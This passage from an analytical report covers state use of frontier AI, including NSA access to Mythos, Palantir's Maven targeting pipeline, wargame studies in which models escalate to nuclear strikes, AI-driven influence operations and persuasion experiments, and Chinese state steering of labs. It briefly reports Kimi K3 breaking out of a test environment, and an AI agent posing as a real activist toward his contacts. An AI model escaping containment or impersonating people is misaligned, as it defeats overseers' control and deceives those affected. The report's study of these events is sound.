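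The evidence for defensive use is somewhat better. In June Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that Rudd was describing a controlled exercise, in which authorized hackers attack an organization's own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The official's account is less alarming, but it also supports the report that the NSA was using the model.

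The NSA then lost some of that access because of the government's own action. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the June restriction on Fable 5 imposed export controls that also covered Mythos 5. Some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos, and the testers lost it because their permission came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected users. The NSA was using the model on Anthropic's terms, and a rule meant to protect national security interrupted its work.

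By August the NSA wanted much broader access. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing of new models. The NSA therefore helps judge whether new models are dangerous, and it may also want to use their dangerous abilities.

### How Maven helps select targets

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to label drone footage automatically. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system, and in May 2025 it raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a "program of record", which gives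 it a regular place in the budget. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system for 2027.

Every US regional command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official told Harper's conference audience in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000.

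In general terms, a strike planned with Maven goes through five steps:

1. The system collects satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intelligence reports. The command responsible for the Middle East drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. Blue outlines show friendly forces and areas where strikes are forbidden.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects each label. A language model can answer questions about the area, compare detections over time or suggest courses of action.
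4. Another program ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A person chooses an option and orders the strike, then watches the result through the same system.

Errors can enter at any of these steps. A vision model may mistake a water truck for a missile launcher. An out-of-date database may still list a building as a barracks after it has become a clinic. A language model may suggest that several vehicles belong to one unit because they often appear together, when they only share a petrol station. The ranking program matches weapons to targets without checking whether the targets are correct, so it will then find an efficient way to strike a misidentified target.

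The last safeguard is the person who approves the strike. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting targets. This is true in a formal sense, but the safeguard weakens if people have little time, and their review can become a formality. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports an official's claim that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an Army unit used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, one person would have 72 seconds for each. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two figures come from different settings and nobody has shown that a real unit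 works at that rate.

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement. That may be right, but its figures cover speed, output and staff. To support the claim about quality, the Pentagon would have to publish how often people struck the wrong target with and without the system.

### Maven and Claude in Iran

Stanley said Maven helped the United States strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, an average of 342 a day. CSIS puts the first day at more than 1,000, which would leave an average of about 324 for the other 37 days. The steep fall suggests that software was soon not the main limit on the pace of strikes. The easiest targets may have been gone, or commanders may have been short of aircraft and munitions.

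A frontier model's contribution is much harder to identify. Claude supplied Maven's language abilities, and according to press reports, the military used Claude through Maven in Iran and through another Palantir system when capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. No public account shows which decisions Claude influenced. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. That would be a large contribution, but no published test supports either number.

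### Autonomous weapons and the rules for them

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Maven does not fit this definition if a person approves each target. Most of the money for military AI does not go to frontier labs. The 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy. Tom's Hardware reports that $9.4 billion of this was for uncrewed aircraft and $1.2 billion for supporting AI software, though its headline wrongly attributes the full amount to Maven.

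Frontier models are poorly suited to steering a small drone, which must respond quickly using a cheap chip and may lose its radio link. They could be more useful for helping an operator command a whole swarm. In January 2026, the Pentagon announced a $100 million prize competition for software that would let people direct swarms by voice. Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI had entered, and that OpenAI's technology would turn spoken commands into digital instructions for other companies' systems. It would not control the drones or choose targets. That division is sensible, but a model that transcribed "hold" as "go" could still cause an attack.

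The main rule is Directive 3000.09, and OpenAI's Pentagon agreement cites the January 2023 version. It says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do that by deciding where and for how long a weapon may search, without approving each attack. People often describe the directive as a requirement to keep a human in the loop, which is stricter than what it says.

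The directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before full development and again before units receive them. Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Because the directive covers weapons, it barely addresses software that only recommends targets, so a unit could comply fully even if its officers approved Maven's suggestions too quickly.

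By contrast, Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 pushes for faster adoption. It includes the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic rejected, calls for the department to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and sets up a board that can waive internal rules that slow adoption. Its seven leading projects include Swarm Forge, which is to find ways of fighting with and against swarms, and Agent Network, which is to apply AI agents to battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned models.

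That trade-off is defensible for office chatbots but less so for weapons, because 30 days is very little time to find the rare failures that matter most. The strategy does not repeal the directive, so a new weapon still needs its reviews. The greater danger is that officials will approve a model as office software and later connect it to something lethal.

Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. The defence acts for 2024 and 2025 require the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to its directive on autonomous weapons and to report each year, through 2029, on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2025 act also states that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed stronger rules in the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar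 the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, kill without human authorization or conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

With so few statutes, contracts set many of the rules, as procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues in George Washington University's *The NSA’s Continued Use of Anthropic* (2026). The two parties to a contract can quickly adapt it to a new model, but they often write it in secret, and voters have no say in it.

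### What models do in simulated crises

If officers ask models to suggest courses of action, it matters what the models tend to suggest. Researchers have studied this by having models play national leaders in invented crises.

In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let eight copies of one model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three starting situations. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent, but its behavior is weak evidence about the models that companies sell.

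Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a harder game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. It had about 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

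At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or chose to give way to its opponent, although some reduced the violence for a time. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three-quarters of its games with one, because it became much more willing to escalate as time ran out. A commander who tested it only without deadlines might have thought it cautious.

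The 95% figure represents 20 of 21 games among three models that played each other repeatedly, and is not an estimate of how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. Payne put the models in severe crises where losing had very serious consequences, and did not test human players in the same game. The models may also have treated the game as fiction, where using a nuclear weapon kills nobody. Each model acted as head of state, whereas in Maven a model advises an officer. The officer can ignore the advice, but a tired officer who has seen the model be right 50 times may not.

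*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, includes the human comparison that Payne's study lacks, though it uses a different and less extreme scenario. It compares the choices of 214 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China with those of simulated teams. People and models agreed on much of the general approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them significantly. This suggests that Payne's result depends more on the particular models and game than on a general property of AI.

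Models can also advise countries differently. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). The models often recommended less escalation to China or Russia than to the United States or Britain. An officer who saw only the advice to Washington could not detect this difference.

All of these studies use models that the labs have since replaced, but they are still useful as a guide to what to test. Before using a model for planning, the Pentagon could run the same simulated crisis with and without a deadline, swap the countries' names, and compare officers who have the model's advice with officers who don't. The last test would be the most informative because the simulations leave out how people and models influence each other.

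### Does military use require a takeover?

The sixth claim of the forecast, that soldiers and spies will use frontier models, has come true without the fourth and fifth. The state owns none of the labs that supply GenAI.mil and Maven, and it has not merged them. Military use is therefore not evidence that a takeover is under way. The decisive models may not exist yet, and the state may want those for itself, but the growth of GenAI.mil is not evidence for either possibility.

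Ordinary purchasing has suited the Pentagon well so far. According to Defense One, Stanley told a cybersecurity conference in September that he would rather license software than own it, because the company then has to keep developing it. He said new purchasing methods had cut the time to choose a supplier from months to days. The slow part now comes after that choice, and getting a product from the first announcement to permission to run on military networks can still take 18 months. Owning OpenAI would not shorten that, because the Pentagon's own procedures cause the delay.

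The military wants to own some infrastructure where its needs differ from those of other customers. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. The department has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme under which the government would own secure data centres and contractors would run them. This would move towards public ownership of compute, but the labs would still control the training and release of their own models.

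Dependence is the stronger argument for a later takeover. After the break with Anthropic, Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" on its classified networks and promised that this would never happen again. Bringing in OpenAI, Google and xAI reduces the need to control any one of them, but it does less to reduce dependence on Palantir, which connects the models to the military's data. An office can change its chatbot fairly easily. Palantir's Maven would be harder to replace, because more than 100,000 people now use it and it has already replaced several older systems. If dependence leads the government to demand control over a company, Palantir may be a likelier target than a lab, although it has shown much less willingness to refuse the Pentagon's requests.

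Having several suppliers also doesn't help the Pentagon if they all make the same decision. Amodei wants every American lab to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI has proposed a shared limit on capability. If all the labs adopted either proposal, the Pentagon would have nobody else to buy from. Graham reports that Stanley has already rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Military dependence could therefore turn a safety measure into a dispute over who controls the labs, and officials could cite the rivalry with China to support their case.

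Even then, they would not need to take over a company to keep using the models they already have. Anthropic could not switch off the Claude models it had already delivered, and a priority order under the Defense Production Act might secure more computing capacity for existing models. But the Pentagon could not get the next model that way. If the government believed its forces would soon lose a war without that model, and the only lab able to build it had stopped work, the government would have a motive to take over the lab. It would also need the researchers who had stopped to resume their work.

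## Manipulation: persuasion and influence operations by states

The forecast also predicts that the state will use its models to manipulate people. States did this long before AI, with leaflets, radio stations and, in the 2010s, offices of paid commenters who posed as ordinary citizens. A frontier model makes the work much cheaper, but it is less certain whether it changes many minds.

### What a model adds

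Earlier propagandists mostly knew their audiences as groups, through censuses, polls and informants. A model can estimate one person's age, politics and grievances from thousands of their posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform, linked to a technology company in Istanbul, that targeted voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. Its operators used Claude to combine census data with millions of voter records and look for divisions over race, religion and royalty.

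A ministry that might once have tested three slogans on a focus group can now have a model write hundreds of versions in an afternoon and use software to count which ones people share. An operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 invented news sites. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

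False personas used to require staff who could keep each persona's story consistent. Now a file can hold a persona's biography and opinions, and the model can use it to write in the same voice every day. The Malaysian platform ran about a thousand fake accounts, and its software made each one look like a normal user's for a while before using it in an influence operation.

AI probably changes influence operations most in long private conversations, because a paid commenter can hold only a few at once and has to know the language. Anthropic found that a China-aligned operator who spoke no Arabic had used Claude for several days to try to infiltrate Uyghurs in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. In another case, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist.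 The agent then discussed politics with his contacts in his name, apparently without their knowledge.

### How persuasive are the models?

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A computer randomly assigned them an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

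The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

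The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues coached the debaters on the AI that had beaten them, but this narrowed the gap only a little. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

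Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This correlation doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, which would help a propagandist who doesn't care whether claims are true.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from earlier experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically for persuasion increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%. If an ordinary conversation moved people by 8 points, a 51% gain would raise that to about 12. Tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model had less effect.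 The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

These results suggest that detailed personal profiles are less useful for persuasion than people often fear, although profiles can still help a state choose whom to contact or threaten. They also suggest that a state needs a model it can retrain rather than the largest one, and anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it.

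The fourth experiment in 2026 measured behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference is large and the decision was real, but giving away pennies from a bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

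### Paid volunteers and everyone else

People in an experiment have agreed to talk and are paid to stay, while someone who gets a political message from a stranger can delete it. Suppose a state contacts a million people and 1% of them hold a full conversation. If each of those 10,000 people moves by 13 points, the average for the whole million moves by 0.13 points.

The effect also fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared. A state would probably have to keep talking to people to maintain the effect, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would strengthen it or just annoy them.

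The effect of distrust is harder to estimate. In earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, but a label naming a foreign intelligence service might. The experiments also gave each participant only one persuader, whereas in an election the other side can use AI too.

But the experiments look more realistic if the persuader is a chatbot that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week without being paid, sometimes about politics.

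### The operations that labs caught

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6. Category 4 means the content has reached mainstream media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) cover the Chinese cases below, and Anthropic's report covers the rest.

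| Operation | Who ran it, according to the lab | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | Chinese law enforcement | At most 4 views for a YouTube video and 108 for a meme on the art site Pixiv |
| Complaints that data centres raise Americans' electricity bills | Probably a private Chinese company working for provincial governments | Category 1 |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | A Russian state-directed operation | Category 4 |
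| "Soft war" campaigns at home and abroad | People working in or for three Iranian state institutions | Category 3 |
| Attacks on the Muslim Brotherhood and files on UN investigators | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Category 3 |

The Takaichi case shows that a refusal may achieve little. In October 2025, shortly before Takaichi became prime minister, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit her. The model refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to the user, teams in one province had 300 operators and had experimented with Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1, which they could run on their own machines.

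The user also recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments.

Harassment may have worked better than persuasion, since a campaign that hardly anyone sees can still frighten its target. The user described operators who spread a fake obituary of a living dissident and posed as American immigration officials to warn another. According to the reports, some targets lost followers or stopped posting. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but it found matching material online.

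Reach seems to depend mostly on who posts the content. In a case linked to the Russian network Rybar, a user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. Their views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, on an account with over 600,000. In the Central African Republic, the operators already had a radio station through which they could reach an audience.

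A lab can see only what people do with its own models, so the most careful operators may be missing from these reports. OpenAI also has an interest in publicizing foreign campaigns against data centres and against itself, but its report gave that campaign the lowest possible rating, which makes the finding of low reach more credible.

### Plans in China and the United States

In August 2025 two Vanderbilt University researchers drew attention to internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents* presents them as evidence of a system that collects personal data, builds precise profiles and spreads AI-generated propaganda. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, but Defense One (2025) notes that direct government control has not been publicly confirmed.

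The GoLaxy documents include profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) could not verify the documents at the time, and GoLaxy denied the claims. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reports that the company had also profiled over 5,000 Taiwanese accounts but seemed to have used its system only in the Indo-Pacific. The documents are therefore evidence that GoLaxy prepared for a campaign in the United States, but not that it ran one. They also don't show how many people GoLaxy persuaded anywhere.

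The US military wants similar tools. The Intercept (2025) obtained a document in which US Special Operations Command says it hopes to use machine learning to "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments". The document lists technology the command wants to buy within five to seven years. Futurism describes a separate wish list from the Joint Special Operations Command, which sought software to generate convincing online personas. Both documents are evidence of intent, much like GoLaxy's American profiles, since neither is a contract.

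The Pentagon has also run fake accounts, though before the current models existed. Researchers exposed one set of campaigns in 2022, which Lawfare writes had attracted almost no engagement. The Pentagon then ordered a review of its secret psychological operations, partly because officials feared that fake personas would damage American credibility even when the messages were true. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the military had secretly used fake accounts during the pandemic to disparage a Chinese Covid vaccine in the Philippines, a message that could do harm even with little engagement.

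The public evidence of AI use in actual operations is stronger for China than for the United States. That may be partly because American labs publish reports about accounts they have banned, which would not normally include a military customer using their models under contract. The difference in targets is clearer. The Chinese operations also targeted the government's critics at home, where the police could arrest them, whereas the American documents concern audiences abroad.

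### What American law forbids

The main domestic restriction is a sentence that Congress has put in spending laws since the 1950s, which bars agencies from using public money for unauthorized "publicity or propaganda" within the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, applies this to covert propaganda, meaning material that hides the government as its source. In 2015 it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the rule by writing a message for supporters to post on social media that didn't tell readers the agency had written it. But the GAO can't punish anyone, and the Justice Department doesn't consider itself bound by the GAO's interpretation.

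A permanent law applies a similar ban to the Pentagon. Another forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. The Smith-Mundt Act covers only the State Department and the agency that runs Voice of America, though people often cite it as a general ban on domestic propaganda. Since 2013 the act has let both agencies make their foreign broadcasts available to Americans, but they still may not spend money to influence American opinion.

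None of these laws stops the government from openly arguing for its policies. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade people but may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. A chatbot that carried the government's name and praised the president's tax plan would therefore be hard to challenge under the First Amendment, though Congress could cut off its funding.

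Secret persuasion is more often illegal than open persuasion, but citizens would struggle to prove that it had affected them. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to official pressure on social networks because the plaintiffs couldn't link their injuries closely enough to what officials had done. That link would be even harder to prove for someone who changed their mind after talking to a slanted chatbot.

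The rules for persuading foreigners are much looser. A 2019 law affirmed that the military may conduct secret information operations and treated them as traditional military activity. These operations can therefore avoid the presidential approval that covert action requires, although the Pentagon has to report to Congress. The distinction between foreign and domestic audiences is hard to maintain online, because an English-language post written for readers in Manila can reach Americans within minutes. The domestic ban may not apply if the military didn't intend to influence Americans.

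### Would a takeover make manipulation worse?

A takeover would probably change little for influence operations abroad. A government can already retrain an open model so that it won't refuse requests, or buy access to a frontier model under a contract that permits all lawful uses. Even Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not foreign propaganda.

A takeover could matter much more at home. Most of the documented operations failed to find an audience, but a state that controlled OpenAI would immediately have around a billion users. It could train the model to leave out certain arguments about a war, and people would read the answers because they had asked the questions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the models could gain this kind of influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. State control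 would give that influence to officials, who might also get users' conversations. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people exercise their free-speech rights, but it makes exceptions for law enforcement.

Outsiders could catch a crude attempt by asking the model the same questions before and after an update. Subtle omissions would be harder to find, especially if the government had merged the labs and left no other American model for comparison. Employees might leak the instructions, though security clearances would make that riskier.

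State control of frontier labs could reduce some influence operations that states don't direct. Five of the nine operations in Anthropic's report had no known state direction, and a government could require identity checks that made it harder for such operators to get frontier models. But many of them could switch to open models, and the labs already ban the accounts they catch.

A government takeover could also make labs less likely to disclose foreign influence operations. Anthropic publicly traced one campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close American security partner. A state-run lab would have diplomatic reasons not to disclose such a case, and stronger reasons not to disclose its own government's operations.

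The risk therefore depends on which powers the state acquires. Under Amodei's plan, an agency could block a dangerous model but would not train models or write their instructions. Officials who controlled training could change what a popular chatbot tells its users.

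## How China directs its AI companies and its military use of AI

Chinese officials already influence what popular chatbots tell their users, although most of the country's leading labs are private companies. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess a chatbot's security and register it with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. The authorities can keep a chatbot off the market, which would count as a government takeover under a definition that requires only the power to forbid a release.

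The Cairo Review calls the Chinese system "state steering" because Beijing can influence private companies in so many ways that it has little need to own them. American officials have some similar powers, but Chinese officials have more and face fewer legal challenges when they use them.

### How the steering works

The newest lever is export control. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence, or not at all. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a large model would need a licence if it passed any one of three thresholds:

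- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model.
- It ranks in the global top ten on some measure, such as performance, use or safety.

Epoch AI estimates that no Chinese model released by late October had reached the first threshold, and that the largest had used about a fifth of the compute needed to reach it. Four models passed the second, including Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot. The third could apply to almost any successful model, because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a somewhat narrower rule, in which the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data".

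The licences are still a proposal, but companies already have to register these exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that this duty took effect immediately, although it is not settled which activities it covers. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the account said that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps without an export licence. Under the draft, open-source releases would also receive licences automatically. For now, registration mainly lets the ministry track who is exporting what.

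Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities after the ministry proposed banning exports of the most dangerous cyber tools, but before the rule was final. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. The companies may have had their own reasons, since Tencent's chief AI scientist has said that models will soon be able to do real harm. But the timing suggests that a draft rule can change what a Chinese lab releases.

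Officials also use data rules to direct AI companies. In September 2026 the cyberspace regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The same month, Anthropic accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Sending users' questions to Claude would be one way to collect such answers, so the regulator's check on Moonshot and Anthropic's accusation may concern the same conduct, though that is a guess.

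Besides restricting data, the state limits foreign travel by some people who work in AI. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. China has long required this of nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies, but rarely of staff at private companies. By September the authorities had extended the rule to the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking.

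Beijing's clearest intervention in a foreign deal was making Meta unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Meta had agreed to the purchase in December 2025. China's economic planning agency led a security review of the deal, and the authorities reportedly barred two founders from leaving China during the investigation. ChinaTalk points out that the draft export rules would let the commerce ministry require a licence for such a sale, so moving to Singapore would no longer help a company avoid Chinese controls.

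Beijing influences which chips the labs use. President Trump said in the spring of 2026 that China had mostly refused to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own", according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Trump is not the best source on Chinese policy, but McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also describes official guidance meant to limit the labs' use of foreign chips. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, gives the state a larger role in supplying compute within China. According to the Cairo Review, the plan provides for government purchases of computing services, leasing, and a national system that monitors computing capacity and assigns work to it.

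State-owned companies are important customers too. The agency that supervises the largest ones has pushed them to invest in compute and support the AI Plus programme, which spreads AI through the economy. A lab that sells to state banks, power companies and telephone networks has a strong commercial reason to build what the programme promotes, even without orders from officials.

Chinese law requires companies to let Communist Party members organize at work, but there is very little public evidence of what these groups do inside AI labs, so their influence is hard to judge. The leadership's contacts with founders are more visible. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, its founder Liang Wenfeng met Xi Jinping at a symposium for private entrepreneurs.

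Officials can use these measures to block a release, a sale or a trip, and to push a lab towards certain chips and customers. None of the examples shows officials choosing a lab's research methods or telling it which model to train next.

### Why Beijing may not want to own a lab

Seizing a lab could easily destroy much of its value. The Cairo Review argues that Chinese AI depends on young engineers, ambitious founders and fierce competition between companies in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. A nationalized lab might lose its best researchers and spend its time satisfying officials. jhallard predicts something similar for an American lab under coercion. Chinese officials seem to share the concern, since their policy documents emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms.

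State ownership of labs might also weaken China's AI influence abroad. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how Chinese labs publish their models' weights and charge low prices. Developers around the world then build on the models and improve them, which attracts more developers. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Foreign companies might hesitate to depend on a lab that the Chinese state openly owned. They would hesitate less over models they could download and run themselves, since they wouldn't have to send the lab any data.

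These drawbacks don't guarantee that Beijing will hold back, because it already accepts some of them. Travel limits may push ambitious engineers to leave China early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict. The limits also make it riskier for Chinese researchers abroad to return. The AI researcher Toby Walsh joked that their trips home might now be "one way journeys". When Alibaba withheld its newest weights, it gave up some of the openness that had made Qwen popular. The Cairo Review sees a gradual buildup of excessive state direction as the main danger for China. Each restriction may look reasonable, but together they do much of the damage that a seizure would.

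### When Beijing might nationalize anyway

The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures:

1. A single lab or model becomes indispensable while resisting official guidance, especially on military, security or social matters.
2. A model causes a major safety or political incident.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, perhaps over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
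4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China depends on private firms with different incentives from the state's.
5. Beijing loses control over compute, for instance because its labs rely on data centres abroad.

Even then, according to the article, officials would probably start with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions, and would seize a company only if those measures failed.

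Several of the conditions have already occurred in milder form. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Mythos arguably crossed the kind of capability threshold the Cairo Review describes. Publicly, Beijing has responded to such risks with draft export rules and new safety standards, and has left the labs with their owners.

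The compute conditions have come closest to being met. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than other Chinese developers on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts large-scale remote access to such data centres for companies headquartered in China. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. That would be a serious setback for one company, but DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Beijing developer, have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether those systems can handle long training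 runs.

No public evidence suggests that a Chinese lab has refused an important government request the way Anthropic did. If a lab did refuse, officials could turn to a competitor. The first condition therefore looks furthest from being met, and several labs of similar quality would have to fail or fall behind before that changed.

### Is there a Chinese Project?

Public evidence doesn't suggest that China has a single secret project to build AGI. McFaul and Bresnick, who study thousands of Chinese military documents and favour tighter controls on China, write that to their knowledge the best Chinese models come from commercial labs, not the government. Those labs still release competing models and use different mixes of foreign and domestic chips. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China's leading researchers had begun to merge into one collective by this stage.

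A secret project could exist without leaving much public evidence, but one large enough to overtake the American labs would need many of China's scarce advanced chips and best researchers. Outsiders would probably notice if Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek lost key staff at the same time or stopped releasing new models. The travel restrictions could help Beijing assemble such a project later, because officials have had to identify the people they consider most important. But a government that only wanted to prevent leaks would impose the same restrictions.

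### What the Chinese military asks for

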